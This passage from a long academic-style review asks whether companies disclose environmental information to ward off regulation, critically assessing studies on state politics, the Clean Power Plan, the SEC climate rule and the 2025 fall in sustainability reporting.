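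Toms measured exposure to a country's general political conditions rather than to a particular threatened law. A company could face high risk with no environmental bill in prospect, or low risk in a stable democracy about to tax its emissions. The annual report is also an odd way to influence a foreign government. Toms argued that shareholders demand social information partly to manage political risk, so companies in unstable countries may have been reassuring investors at home.

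The link with risk abroad was also less robust than the link with size. The coefficient on risk fell almost to zero when Toms included the other main variables and measured disclosure in sentences per page. Companies in riskier countries wrote more about social matters but did not clearly give them more prominence.

### The politics of a firm's home state

Political differences within the United States are a closer measure of the threat of a specific kind of law. Hoover and Fafatas (2018), in *Political environment and voluntary disclosure in the U.S.*, studied S&P 500 companies that received a voluntary annual questionnaire on emissions and climate plans from CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project. They reasoned that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favour carbon regulation, and tested whether companies headquartered in more Democratic states were more likely to answer.

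They were, and they were also more likely to let CDP publish their answers and tended to receive higher scores for disclosure. Permission to publish matters because a private answer cannot help prevent a law.

Hoover and Fafatas also tried to separate fear of regulation from local opinion by measuring both which party held political power in a state and which party the public preferred. Public preference should predict disclosure if companies were conforming to their neighbours' values, but power should matter more if they were worried about new rules, since officials write the rules. The results suggested that power mattered more, and Hoover and Fafatas concluded that concern about regulatory threats explained the pattern better than social norms did.

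That comparison makes this one of the better cross-sectional tests, because most studies of size cannot distinguish the political cost hypothesis from legitimacy theory. The two measures could diverge somewhat because party preference was changing quickly. According to Gallup polls that Hoover and Fafatas cite, Democrats had a plurality in 42 states in 2008 but in only 26 by 2011.

The location of a company's headquarters is nevertheless an imprecise measure of the regulatory threat it faces. A company with its head office in New York might have refineries that are regulated by Texas officials. A federal limit on carbon would apply to both sites regardless of which party ran either state. Companies also choose where to locate, and the industries that cluster in California differ from those in Texas. Managers and employees in Democratic states may also care more about climate change, and a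 measure of statewide opinion might not capture their views.

In *Does Politics Influence Environmental, Social, and Governance Disclosure?*, Moretti, Terzani and De Novellis (2025) studied 760 listed American companies between 2013 and 2020. They used a Bloomberg score for how much each company disclosed about its environmental, social and governance record. They measured a company's politics by its employees' political donations, and its state's politics by whether both US senators were Democrats.

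Companies in states with two Democratic senators had an average environmental disclosure score of 25.3, compared with 22.3 elsewhere. Moretti and colleagues attributed higher disclosure to liberal values and the expectations of employees, citizens and other stakeholders, whereas Hoover and Fafatas had attributed it to the threat of regulation. The party of a state's senators is a poor measure for distinguishing these explanations, because senators reflect the views of their state's voters but make federal law, which applies to companies in every state.

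The regression results also support the values explanation less than Moretti and colleagues claim. A one-unit shift in employee donations towards the Democrats (about one standard deviation) was associated with a fall of 0.75 points in the overall disclosure score in states without two Democratic senators, and a rise of only 0.13 points in states with two. For environmental disclosure alone, the fall was 1.11 points and the rise 0.42. More liberal companies therefore disclosed more only in states with two Democratic senators, and the difference there was small.

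Comparisons of this kind can easily mislead, as the industry averages show. Employees of utilities leaned furthest towards the Republicans in their donations, yet utilities had the highest average disclosure scores of any industry. This fits the political cost hypothesis, because regulators watch utilities closely, but many utilities also burn a lot of fuel and so have more emissions to report. Financial companies, whose direct emissions are usually small, had the lowest scores.

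### Pressure measured from a firm's own reports

Dobler, Lajili and Zéghal (2015), in *Corporate environmental sustainability disclosures and environmental risk*, studied S&P 500 companies in polluting sectors. They used the companies' risk reporting to estimate how exposed each was to public pressure over the environment. Companies with more environmental risk by this measure disclosed more about the environment, while their environmental performance made no difference.

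The weakness is that both measures come largely from the company's own reporting. A company with cautious lawyers or a big reporting department will probably write more about both environmental risks and the environment in general. The two measures would then rise together even if every company faced the same outside pressure.

*Environmental performance drivers* (2025), by researchers at the universities of Portsmouth and St Andrews, uses a similar source to measure pressure but examines a different outcome, carbon emissions. The researchers analysed the text of annual reports for 2013 to 2022 from non-financial companies in the FTSE All-Share, a broad index of companies listed in London. From this text they built indices of political cost pressure, regulatory compliance, penalties and fines, risk management, and market and social expectations. They then compared these indices with each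 company's Scope 1 emissions, which come directly from its operations, and Scope 2 emissions, which come from producing the energy it buys.

Companies had lower emissions when pressure was higher, and this link was strongest where they wrote about regulation and penalties. The researchers compared each company with itself over time, so stable differences in size or industry could not explain the result. The link persisted when they looked at later years. They present this as an advance for the political cost hypothesis.

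The study does not test the political cost hypothesis's prediction that pressure increases disclosure, because it uses disclosure to measure pressure and emissions as the outcome. Using emissions does avoid comparing a company's statements with its other statements. If the disclosure index does capture outside pressure, the result resembles what Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found for toxic releases, where firms responded to a greater threat of regulation by polluting less.

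The pressure index may capture something other than pressure, because a company that is already cutting emissions has good news to report and therefore good reason to discuss climate rules at length. The researchers tried to address this reverse causation with two-stage least squares, which uses only the part of the index that an outside factor predicts. This works if the outside factor affects emissions only through pressure, which is often difficult to establish.

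A threatened law also differs from an existing one. The strongest results concern regulation and penalties, and the researchers credit mandatory disclosure and outside scrutiny with improving performance. A company that cuts emissions to avoid a fine is complying with a law, which is little evidence of whether it would have published more to prevent that law from passing.

### What a single year can show

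In the lobbying formula, the chance that a national bill passes, *p*, is much the same in any one year for all the firms it would cover. A one-year comparison between those firms therefore mostly reflects differences in their potential losses, *L*. This limits what it can show about whether firms respond to regulatory threat, which depends on what they do when *p* rises.

Suppose that in a quiet year large firms publish an average of 60 sentences on the environment and small firms publish 20. The next year legislators propose a costly bill, and every firm publishes as much as before. A researcher who studies only the second year will find a gap of 40 sentences and may take it as evidence that the bill made large firms disclose more. If the bill had done so, the gap would have grown, perhaps to 60 sentences, but the researcher would need data from both years to see the change.

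One-year studies can still provide evidence against the hypothesis. If firms with more to lose politically had disclosed no more than others, it would be hard to maintain that political costs matter much. Studies often find that larger firms disclose more, which fits the hypothesis but also fits several other explanations. Lim and McKinnon's distinction between sensitive and harmless information allows a stricter test, as does Hoover and Fafatas's distinction between power and opinion, because in each case simpler explanations make different predictions from the hypothesis.

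Studying the same firms as political conditions change avoids the problem of comparing firms of different sizes. *How Do Firms Respond to Political Uncertainty?* (Bird, Karolyi and Ruchti, 2023) examines firms around elections for state governor in the United States, using opinion polls to identify close races and the states in which each firm was active to measure its exposure. Before close elections, firms made more frequent and more detailed voluntary disclosures, including more mentions of risk in filings that referred to the states holding elections. Their business activity fell over the same period, so they did not simply have more events to report. However, these were general disclosures, and a close election creates uncertainty about many policies, so firms may have been informing nervous investors. Testing for a response to environmental regulation requires reports from before and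 after a particular costly rule became more likely.

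## Disclosure before and after environmental rules were proposed

Environmental reporting has grown for decades, so a firm will usually publish more in the year after a government proposes a rule than in the year before, even if the proposal has no effect. Researchers account for this by comparing threatened firms with firms that the rule does not threaten. They subtract the change in disclosure among the unthreatened firms from the change among the threatened firms over the same period, which gives a *difference-in-differences* estimate.

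Suppose a government proposes to limit emissions from cement plants. Over the next year, the average cement maker goes from writing 20 sentences about the environment to 35, and the average food company goes from 10 to 18. The cement makers added 15 sentences and the food companies 8, so the estimated effect of the proposal is 7 sentences. The cement makers' higher starting point does not distort this estimate the way it would distort a comparison for a single year.

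The estimate is right only if the cement makers would also have added eight sentences had the government proposed nothing. Researchers call this the *parallel trends* assumption. Nobody can observe it directly, but it is easier to believe if disclosure in the two groups moved together in earlier years. The result also depends on the unit. Disclosure grew by 80 percent at the food companies and 75 percent at the cement makers, so a researcher who worked in percentages would conclude that the threat had slightly reduced disclosure. The method also measures how much firms responded but not why, since cement makers might add the same seven sentences whether they hoped to defeat the limit or were preparing for it.

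### New Zealand's Resource Management Act

In 1991 New Zealand passed the Resource Management Act, which brought most of the country's rules on the use of land, air and water into one law. Lemon and Cahan (1997), in *Environmental Legislation and Environmental Disclosures*, measured how the environmental disclosures of firms directly affected by the Act changed after it passed. If political costs drove the change, the most politically visible firms should have increased their disclosures most.

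Politically visible firms generally increased their disclosure more after the rules were proposed. Lemon and Cahan used six measures of political visibility, plus three that combined the six statistically, so the finding does not depend on a single proxy. It also held both when they recorded only whether a firm had disclosed more and when they measured how much more. The yes-or-no version is a useful check because visible firms tend to start with longer reports, so they can add many sentences with only a small proportional increase.

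The less visible firms may not be a good comparison group. Large, well-known companies could have been expanding their environmental reports faster than others in the early 1990s anyway, for instance because overseas customers asked for the information. In a before-and-after comparison, that growth would look like an effect of the Act.

The Act had also passed by the time the firms published their later reports, so the firms could no longer hope to stop it. In the earlier formula, *p* and *q* both equal 1, and disclosure is worthwhile only if it reduces the firm's loss under the law by more than it costs (*L* − *M* > *C*). That is possible because local and regional councils decide whether a firm may discharge waste or take water, and on what conditions. A firm that councillors trust might get easier conditions.

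Innes and Sam found evidence of a similar reward in the United States. They studied the 33/50 programme, in which federal regulators asked companies to cut their toxic releases voluntarily. Regulators scrutinised participants less, and companies joined partly because they expected this. But joining meant promising to cut pollution, a bigger step than writing about it in an annual report.

The New Zealand firms may have wanted lenient treatment, or they may simply have been describing how they complied. Lemon and Cahan concluded that their results supported the political cost hypothesis. That seems fair if the hypothesis means that firms use reporting to reduce any loss from government action. The results support the narrower idea, that firms disclose to keep laws from passing, much less. They also do not show whether firms had either motive or were preparing for the Act's requirements.

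### Threats to a firm's own industry and to others

To test whether firms disclose to pre-empt regulation, researchers need a rule that legislators or officials might still drop. In *Responding to public and private politics*, Reid and Toffel (2009) studied the threat of state regulation of greenhouse gases when there was no general federal limit on them. They examined whether S&P 500 companies shared their climate strategies and emissions through CDP's annual questionnaire.

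The measure of threat distinguished state threats to regulate a company's own industry from threats to regulate other industries. If a state was considering a limit on power plants, for example, that would be a direct threat to an electric utility and an indirect one to a retailer.

Both kinds of threat made companies more likely to take part. The response to indirect threats is hard to explain as preparation, since a retailer has no compliance work to do for a rule about power plants. The retailer might be trying to pre-empt a law that would extend the rule to shops and warehouses, though nobody had yet written one. Reid and Toffel drew a different explanation from research on social movements. They thought that regulatory threats and activist campaigns make managers more receptive to what a movement wants, even in companies that the movement has not targeted. A manager could respond this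 way without expecting to influence any legislator.

Reid and Toffel also measured a rival explanation for disclosure, pressure from activist shareholders. Shareholders can file resolutions to be voted on at a company's annual meeting, and some of these request climate information. Companies were more likely to disclose when shareholders had filed resolutions against them or against others in their industry. Activist shareholders are a more obvious audience for CDP answers than state legislators, because CDP sends its questionnaire on behalf of investors. In 2014 it represented 767 investors with $92 trillion in assets, according to CDP's *state by state report 2014* (2014).

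Measuring pressure from both regulators and shareholders is better than measuring only one, but the two are unlikely to be independent. Environmental groups that lobby states to regulate an industry may also encourage shareholders to file resolutions against the same companies in the same year. States also tend to threaten industries with large emissions or poor reputations. Some companies that seemed to respond to a threatened rule may have been responding to the public concern that led to it.

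### The Clean Power Plan

The most detailed study of a threatened rule concerns the Clean Power Plan, which would have limited carbon dioxide from existing power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the plan in June 2014, four years after the Waxman-Markey climate bill failed in the Senate. The EPA finalized it in August 2015, but it never took effect.

*Online Appendix for 'Voluntary Climate Action and Credible Regulatory Threat'* (Hsueh, 2019) summarises a test that used the Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies, from 2011 to 2015. American companies faced the Plan in the last two of those years. Foreign companies form the comparison group because they did not face it, or at least not to the same degree.

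Companies decided whether to answer CDP's questionnaire and, if they did, how much to reveal. CDP scored respondents' disclosure out of 100, but companies that didn't respond had no score, so averages can be misleading. If the Plan persuaded reluctant companies to send in answers that revealed little for the first time, the average score would fall even though more companies were disclosing and none was disclosing less. Hsueh therefore modeled the two decisions together, allowing unmeasured traits, such as an enthusiastic chief executive, to influence both.

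The simplest comparison is between American and foreign companies before and after the proposal. Hsueh's *Credible and Stable Regulation Encourages Voluntary Climate Action*, in The Regulatory Review, reports that the two groups had about the same average score from 2011 to 2013 and that American scores rose more sharply in 2014. The earlier similarity makes it more plausible that the groups would have kept moving in parallel without the proposal, though three years is a short record. American companies also became more likely than foreign ones to answer at all. An ASU News interview with Hsueh, *Contrary to popular belief, corporations often proactively address climate issues* (2025), puts that difference at close to 10 percent.

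Other factors, such as the Obama administration's other climate initiatives, might have affected American companies in 2014, so Hsueh added a third comparison, between companies with and without an executive responsible for climate change. Companies with such an executive could answer the questionnaire more cheaply, so they should respond more to a regulatory threat. The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works.

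| Companies | Answered before | Answered after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| American, with a climate manager | 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| American, without one | 40% | 48% | +8 points |
| Foreign, with a climate manager | 70% | 80% | +10 points |
| Foreign, without one | 40% | 45% | +5 points |

Among American companies, disclosure rose 12 points more at those with climate managers than at those without. Among foreign companies the difference was 5 points, which might reflect a worldwide trend for companies with climate managers to disclose more. Subtracting 5 from 12 leaves a *triple-difference* estimate of 7 points. This removes the effect of any event that raised disclosure equally at all American companies, but the estimate may still include the effects of other climate policies, which could easily have mattered more to American companies with climate managers.

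After the proposal, American companies with climate managers were about two times more likely to take part, according to The Regulatory Review. According to the ASU News interview about a book that covers more companies and runs to 2020, their odds of taking part were over 50 percent higher than those of American companies without such a manager. The effect is positive in both sources, but its size is evidently not settled.

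The study provides better evidence that the Plan led American companies to respond to CDP than that it led them to disclose more in their responses. Among companies that responded, those with climate managers scored about 5 points higher than those without before the EPA proposed the Plan and about 14 points higher afterward. But this 9-point increase occurred regardless of where companies were based, whereas a threat to American companies should have affected mainly them. A worldwide cause, such as the approaching 2015 Paris climate conference, could have produced the same increase everywhere.

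The data on managers are also limited, because Hsueh identified climate managers from answers to the CDP questionnaire, so the information is most likely to be missing for companies that did not take part. Yearly data also can't show whether companies wrote their 2014 answers before or after the EPA published its proposal in June of that year. Companies may have written some of them before they saw the proposal, although many would have known that a rule was coming.

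In the ASU News interview, Hsueh describes a "race to the top" in which close to two-thirds of S&P 500 companies were making voluntary climate disclosures by 2023. But CDP had already received answers from 334 S&P 500 companies, also two-thirds, in 2013, the year before the proposal. The two counts may define participation differently, and the companies in the index change. Even so, the counts do not clearly show that the Plan brought a lasting increase in the number of large American companies answering CDP.

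### What motive the Plan's critics and supporters had

Hsueh concludes that American companies acted "preemptively", in anticipation of stricter regulation. This could mean that they were trying to weaken a rule, preparing for one, or both. Hsueh hypothesized in The Regulatory Review that well-managed companies would disclose to earn goodwill with regulators and avoid costly liabilities, which is also consistent with either motive.

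Most of these companies were probably not preparing for the Plan itself. It would have limited emissions from power plants, which most of the world's 500 largest companies do not run, and answering an investor questionnaire would not have helped a power plant meet its limit. Companies could have been preparing for later rules, since many of them took the Plan as a sign that American regulation would become stricter. Elliott, Janzwood and colleagues offer some support for this in *Rethinking complementarity*, where they argue that companies used CDP more as governments introduced their own disclosure rules, partly because the costs of complying with both overlap. A company that has measured its emissions for one has done much of the work for the other.

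Pre-emption also doesn't easily explain why a bank or a carmaker would disclose. Such a company would have gained little from a weaker rule on power plants, and its answers to CDP would hardly have changed the EPA's position on coal. Its disclosure would count as pre-emption only if it was trying to head off a wider set of climate rules and did not leave this to other companies. Some companies even wanted the Plan to survive, and Sustainable Brands' *The Bar for Corporate Leadership on Climate Has Been Raised* describes companies filing court briefs in support of it.

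Pre-emption is more plausible in the industries with the highest emissions. In energy, utilities and materials, companies with climate managers were two to three times more likely to take part after the proposal, and they scored 8 to 18 points higher than companies in the same sector without one. *Do businesses that disclose climate change information emit less carbon?* (2022) extends the analysis to S&P 500 companies and links disclosure to emissions. In high-emitting sectors, companies that were already carbon-efficient joined CDP to show this to regulators and others. Companies in consumer sectors disclosed a lot whatever their emissions, which the paper calls "cheap talk".

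So at least some companies seem to have disclosed with regulators in mind. But voluntary disclosure theory also predicts that the companies with the best records in a dirty industry would disclose, and those companies may have had the least to fear from the Plan. A utility with few coal plants might even have disclosed to support the rule, because it would raise rivals' costs.

CDP's grades are a poor guide to what companies were doing about their emissions. In the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment's *Corporate accountability*, Hsueh warns that a company could earn an A or a B while its total emissions rose, particularly when it faced no regulatory pressure. The grades may still be a valid measure of disclosure, but an official who took a high grade as proof that a company was limiting its emissions could be mistaken.

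### Getting ready for a reporting rule

When a threatened rule would require disclosure, preparation is easier to recognise, because firms can improve their figures before anyone sees them. In December 2007 Congress gave the EPA money to write a rule requiring large emitters to report their greenhouse gases, with a draft due in nine months and a final version in 18. In *Grow in the Sun*, Chen, Hsieh and Hsu (2025) studied how companies responded from 2008, when the agency began a series of more than 100 meetings about the rule with industry and others.

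The study had no official emissions figures from before the rule, so it estimated each company's carbon dioxide from the carbon monoxide the company already had to report. It then divided the companies in each industry into four equal groups by estimated emissions in 2005. After the rule-making began, each step up from one group to the next came with about 3.5 percent more patents on low-carbon technology. Other environmental patents, such as those on protecting biodiversity, showed no such pattern. Estimated emissions also fell at the high-emitting companies, which makes it less likely that the patents were for show.

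To address the parallel trends assumption, Chen and colleagues reweighted the companies so that the groups' earlier trends matched. They also calculated that their results would hold under departures of 20 to 30 percent from the assumption. A remaining problem is that high emitters in 2008 and 2009 had reason to invent low-carbon technology regardless of what the EPA made them report, because Congress was debating a federal limit on carbon.

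Patents are also a different outcome from disclosure, so the study does not show that companies published more about their emissions in advance. It does suggest that companies changed their behaviour before they had to report anything, largely by hiring inventors who already worked on low-carbon technology. Chen and colleagues attribute this hiring partly to time pressure. The change looks like preparation, because Congress had already ordered a final rule, and companies could hope to influence its thresholds and coverage but had little chance of avoiding it.

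In 2023 California passed SB 261, which requires companies that do business in the state and have at least $500 million in revenue to report their climate risks every two years. The first reports were due in January 2026, but a federal appeals court paused enforcement while business groups challenged the law, and the state announced that reporting would be voluntary in the meantime. Dewey (2026), in *Climate Disclosure Regimes Offer Insights for Future US Policy*, found that over 145 companies had reported by April 2026. Roughly half appeared to be publishing their climate risks for the first time, and many of these were private or smaller American companies.

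These reports are consistent with companies preparing to comply with the law. Some came from obscure companies with no obvious influence over legislators, and nearly all used a format that the law allows. The law had already passed, so reporting could not prevent it. A company that had finished its report when the court intervened would also have saved little by keeping it private.

Dewey infers that the law was prompting new disclosure even without enforcement. That seems right for the first-time reporters, although there is no comparison group of similar companies outside the law. But of the more than 4,000 companies the law covers, fewer than 4 percent filed voluntarily, and fewer than 2 percent were first-time reporters. Others may have prepared without publishing. The published reports were cautious, describing risks in words without estimating what they might cost.

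More than a dozen major corporations, including Apple, Microsoft and Salesforce, endorsed California's disclosure rules, according to ASU News. Several of these supporters were among the companies with the most to report.

### Company targets and government policy

A company can also publish a promise, such as a target for cutting its emissions. In *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape*, Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) collected the climate targets that 2,986 listed American companies announced between 2000 and 2024, mainly from the companies' own reports and securities filings. By 2024, about 1,000 of the companies had a target for reducing emissions.

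Their database also shows that a researcher who used CDP alone would have missed more than half of the companies with a published target in 2023. Of these companies, 58 percent appeared only in the new database, 3 percent appeared only in CDP's data, and 39 percent appeared in both. The gap was much smaller in the early 2010s, when some companies announced targets only through CDP, so it matters less for the study of the Clean Power Plan than for later work. It also means that a company can leave CDP without disclosing less.

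Unusually direct evidence of pre-emption comes from the 1990s, when the Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned electric utilities, openly argued that its members' voluntary emission goals made government regulation unnecessary. Aldy and colleagues regard voluntary goals in that period as an alternative to regulation. They think the relationship has since become more complicated, because companies now set targets while facing a mix of carbon prices, subsidies and emission limits in different places.

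Companies' recent emission targets often resemble the government's. The Bush administration had a goal for emissions per unit of economic output, and in 2010 about half of company targets were of this relative kind. Later administrations set goals for total emissions, and by 2024 more than three-quarters of company targets were also for total emissions. Some companies promised net-zero emissions, meaning they would cut what they could and offset the rest. Their number rose sharply soon after the Biden administration announced a national net-zero goal for 2050, and reached 676.

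The resemblance could reflect preparation for regulation, an attempt to pre-empt it, or simple imitation. Investors were also asking for net-zero targets during the same years. Because the national goal affected all companies and left no comparison group, the timing alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Some companies have been more explicit. Constellation Energy promises carbon-free electricity by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements". That condition is closer to a request for government action than an attempt to avoid it. Duke Energy uses an internal carbon price of $16.53 a ton when it plans investments, to allow for possible future regulation outside North Carolina. This is a good example of preparation, because the price is useful to the company even if nobody outside knows about it.

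Aldy and colleagues use a simple model to show why outsiders struggle to separate voluntary action from the effects of policy. Suppose one of two identical factories pays a carbon tax of $50 a ton. The other pays no tax, but its owner earns $50 worth of goodwill from customers, investors or officials for each ton it cuts. Both will make every cut that costs less than $50 a ton, so their emissions will be the same. A researcher who overlooked the goodwill would conclude that the tax had no effect, and one who overlooked the tax would conclude the same about voluntary action.

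In a preliminary analysis, they also compared emissions at 257 industrial plants belonging to 35 companies. Emissions were about 0.2 percent lower after a plant's owner adopted a target, relative to plants whose owners had none. The estimate is imprecise, and the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 7 percent to a rise of about 7 percent. If targets do not reduce emissions, they cannot prevent a law in the way Maxwell and colleagues described. To prevent one, companies would have to persuade people that the reductions will come later.

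## Disclosure after the threat of regulation receded

If companies disclose to avert a law, disclosure should fall, or at least stop growing, once the proposal is abandoned. The long-term growth of environmental reporting, which complicates studies of proposed rules, could not explain such a fall.

But disclosure could stay high after the threat recedes even if the threat caused it. Suppose a company needs a $3 million system to report its emissions, which costs $500,000 a year to run, and investors' goodwill makes the reports worth $600,000 a year. The company would not build the system for investors alone, since it would take 30 years to recover the cost. But if a threatened law leads it to build the system anyway, it will keep reporting after the law is abandoned, because stopping would save $500,000 a year and lose $600,000.

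Foreign rules have a similar effect, since a company that must report its emissions in Europe saves little by not disclosing them at home. Other companies keep disclosing out of habit, or because the law's supporters may revive it. Continued disclosure is therefore only weak evidence against the hypothesis. A fall in disclosure is stronger evidence for it, as long as companies had no other new reason to disclose less at the time.

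### The Clean Power Plan and the Paris Agreement

The Clean Power Plan looks like a good case for this test, because Hsueh found that American companies became more likely to answer CDP's questionnaire after the EPA proposed the Plan. The Trump administration proposed replacing it in August 2018, according to The Regulatory Review, and later repealed it. But Hsueh's comparison ends in 2015, and no published study appears to have tested how the repeal affected disclosure. The share of S&P 500 companies answering CDP rose from about two-thirds in 2013 to 75 percent in 2025, according to Brasil's *From Ambition to Action* (2026). Without a foreign comparison group, these figures cannot show whether the share would have risen further had the Plan survived.

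The evidence on what companies expected is better. CDP asks them when they think climate regulation will arrive, how likely it is and how large its impact would be. In *Climate Regulation and Emissions Abatement*, Ramadorai and Zeni (2023) combined the three answers into a score for each of 446 listed North American companies. They rated the impact from 1 (low) to 5 (high), multiplied it by the likelihood, and discounted the result for the years until the rule was due. For example, at a discount rate of 8 percent, an impact of 4 with a 75 percent likelihood, five years away, scores about 2.

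From 2011 to 2016, the average score for expected regulation fell from 2.41 to 2.18 among companies that published plans to cut emissions, and from 2.36 to 2.00 among the others. Meanwhile, the number of North American companies that told CDP about their regulatory risks rose from 249 to 410. Disclosure therefore grew while companies expected less regulation. Ramadorai and Zeni found the same decline in scores among companies that had answered every year, so new respondents with low expectations do not explain it. Something other than expected regulation, perhaps pressure from investors, must have caused much of the growth in disclosure.

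They also found that, among companies with similar emissions, the larger ones expected regulation to affect them less. This complicates studies that use size as a proxy for political costs.

Expectations moved only slightly around the Paris Agreement of December 2015, in which 196 countries agreed to limit warming. Companies with plans raised their scores a little in 2015, while the others lowered theirs and then raised them in 2016. Planned cuts also grew in 2016. Actual emissions changed far more, falling in 2017 by an average of 17 percent at companies with plans and 11 percent at the rest. Some of that drop was probably a reversal, since emissions in both groups had risen by about as much in 2016.

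Ramadorai and Zeni's model reproduced such a large reaction only when they added competition for reputation, which made polluting less profitable for a company when its competitors cut their emissions. They estimated this effect at roughly 15 percent of the cost of the model's future carbon levy. If companies compete over disclosure in the same way, none will want to be the first to stop disclosing when a law is dropped.

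In June 2017 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. Expectations of regulation then fell sharply, most of all among companies with plans to cut emissions, and companies moved their horizons for cutting emissions back by a median of two years. Emission cuts shrank and then recovered in 2019, as the model had predicted from the companies' stated beliefs. The fall in expectations may partly reflect changes to CDP's questionnaire in those years, although Ramadorai and Zeni adjusted for them. Companies that wanted milder rules also had some reason to exaggerate the harm from regulation in their answers.

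These results suggest that companies made less effort to cut emissions when the threat weakened. They do not show that companies disclosed less, because the sample includes only companies that kept answering.

Aggarwal (2024), in *The Political Carbon Cycle*, also found a change in conduct. Companies increased their direct emissions by 9.6 percent in the year after a Republican replaced a Democrat in a close election for governor of their headquarters state. When a Democrat replaced a Republican, emissions did not fall. Aggarwal suggests that companies expect fewer new climate rules from Republican governors, though they may also expect weaker enforcement of existing ones.

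### The SEC's climate rule

A more recent case comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what American listed companies must tell investors. In March 2021 it asked for comments on possible climate disclosure rules. A year later it proposed requiring listed companies to report their Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions. All but the smaller ones would also have had to report Scope 3 emissions, which come from their suppliers and customers, if these were material to investors or if the company had set a target that included them.

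The SEC adopted a weaker rule on 6 March 2024 by three votes to two. The rule dropped Scope 3 and required only a subset of large companies to disclose Scope 1 and Scope 2 emissions, if those emissions were material. Opponents sued, and the SEC suspended the rule within a month, before any company had to comply.

*SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Risk Disclosure Rule* (Dewey, 2026) reports that in July 2025, under the Trump administration, the SEC asked an appeals court to decide the case. The court instead returned the matter to the agency. On 29 May 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule, calling it "a dramatic overreach" of its authority and estimating that rescission would save companies about $4.9 billion a year. That August, public pension managers were urging the agency to keep the requirements, according to *Public pension managers urge SEC against scrapping climate disclosures*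 (Chemnick, 2026).

The SEC cited voluntary disclosure both for and against its climate rule. In 2024 it justified the rule partly by documenting that companies' voluntary climate reports were fragmented and hard to compare. In 2026, Dewey notes, it listed voluntary frameworks among the sources that would keep investors informed without the rule. The agency's leadership had changed by then, so companies' reports probably did little to cause the reversal.

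Elsewhere, voluntary disclosure may have helped disclosure laws pass. Owen Hewlett of Gold Standard, which sets standards for carbon credits, suggests this in Trellis' *Why CDP faces an uncertain future after 25 years of progress*. Trellis counts more than 40 jurisdictions that now require emissions disclosure or soon will.

The threat from the SEC's rule receded in stages, so researchers have no single date for its end. The threat of compulsory Scope 3 reporting to the SEC ended in March 2024, while the threat from the rest of the rule weakened with its suspension, the election that November and the proposal to rescind it. California still had its own disclosure laws, and the European Union kept a reduced version of its rules. A large American company could therefore be nearly certain that the SEC would not enforce its rule and still expect to report much of the same information.

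### Fewer imports, but not necessarily more disclosure

Imports provide the best evidence that the SEC's plans changed companies' behavior. A company that moves production to a foreign supplier lowers its own Scope 1 emissions, but the supplier's emissions become part of its Scope 3 emissions. Once companies thought they might have to disclose Scope 3, such outsourcing became less attractive.

Carter, Lee and Yu (2025), in *Real Effects of Proposed Scope 3 Disclosures*, studied customs records for 2,189 non-financial companies from 2018 to 2023. They compared companies that faced the Scope 3 requirement with smaller listed companies that the SEC exempted. After the request for comments in March 2021, the affected companies reduced the volume and weight of their imports relative to the exempt ones.

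Tariffs and the pandemic also disrupted trade in those years and may have affected large companies differently. Carter and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without imports from China, and then with imports from Canada and Mexico alone, and still found a reduction. They also compared companies just above and just below the $250 million size threshold. Their most convincing check looks at imports from companies' own foreign subsidiaries, whose emissions count as Scope 1. Shipping problems would have reduced these imports too, but they did not fall.

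The reduction was concentrated among companies that did not already disclose their emissions voluntarily. These companies may have been preparing for the rule by improving their figures before anyone could see them, rather than trying to prevent it, since quietly changing suppliers would not have persuaded the SEC to drop it. Carter and colleagues did not test whether the same companies began to publish more. Their data also end before the SEC dropped Scope 3, so they cannot show whether imports recovered afterwards.

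### Fewer and shorter reports in 2025

By most measures, American companies published less about the environment in 2025. *The State of Corporate Sustainability Disclosure 2026* (Delmas, Arzumanov and colleagues, 2026) tracked about 540 companies that had belonged to the S&P 500 at some point since 2020. The share publishing a sustainability report fell by 6.8 percentage points, or roughly 37 companies, the first decline since tracking began four years earlier. The share disclosing Scope 1 emissions fell from 83 to 74 percent. Scope 3 disclosure fell only from 50 to 48 percent, and a stricter definition explains part of that drop.

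Sustainability reporting fell less in 2025 than early figures suggested. Fenwick's *Sustainability Reporting is Down in 2025* (2025) cites a Conference Board finding that 52 percent fewer companies in the Russell 3000, a broad American share index, issued reports in the first half of 2025 than in the same period a year before. Many were waiting to see what California and the European Union would require. Trellis' *Hundreds of companies skipped publishing sustainability reports in 2025* reports a full-year fall of 17 percent, so much of the early drop was due to delay. Close to 300 companies that had published in 2024 did not do so in 2025, most of them small or medium-sized.

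The remaining reports also became shorter. The 250 reports from S&P 500 companies reviewed in Morrison's *Sustainability Report Benchmarking* (2025) averaged 70 pages, down from 83 in 2024. Only 36 percent of the companies announced their report with a press release, compared with 76 percent in 2021.

The number of companies answering CDP worldwide fell too, but this is weak evidence about the effect of American politics. More than 24,800 companies answered in 2024, according to CDP Turkey's *CDP 2024 data released*, and about 22,100 in 2025, according to CDP's *Keeping Pace* (2026). More than half of the drop came from CDP's questionnaire for small and medium-sized companies, whose respondents fell from 12,500 to nearly 11,000. Some companies may also have stopped answering because new laws made voluntary answers redundant, rather than because the threat of regulation had receded. Trellis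 cites a University of Zurich study of more than 3,400 companies in 36 countries, which found that companies became 5.5 percent less likely to answer CDP once they faced a disclosure requirement.

Some American companies still saw climate regulation as a threat. E&E News' *Power companies are still planning for climate regulation* describes planning documents in which utilities allow for federal carbon limits under a future president. Some utilities nevertheless cancelled their climate targets in 2025. They told S&P Global that they did so because demand for power was growing, although a weaker threat of regulation would also have made the targets easier to abandon.

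### Political costs from the other side

Delmas and colleagues think politics is the most plausible cause of the 2025 decline, but they infer this from the timing. If politics was the cause, companies may have stopped trying to avert a rule that was no longer coming, or they may have feared attack from politicians who oppose corporate climate commitments.

The company with the $3 million reporting system kept publishing after the threatened law was dropped because its reports were worth $100,000 a year more than they cost. Suppose that hostile state officials now investigate companies with prominent climate programmes, at an expected cost to this company of $200,000 a year. Publishing would then lose it $100,000 a year, so it would stop because of the new threat, not because the old one had ended.

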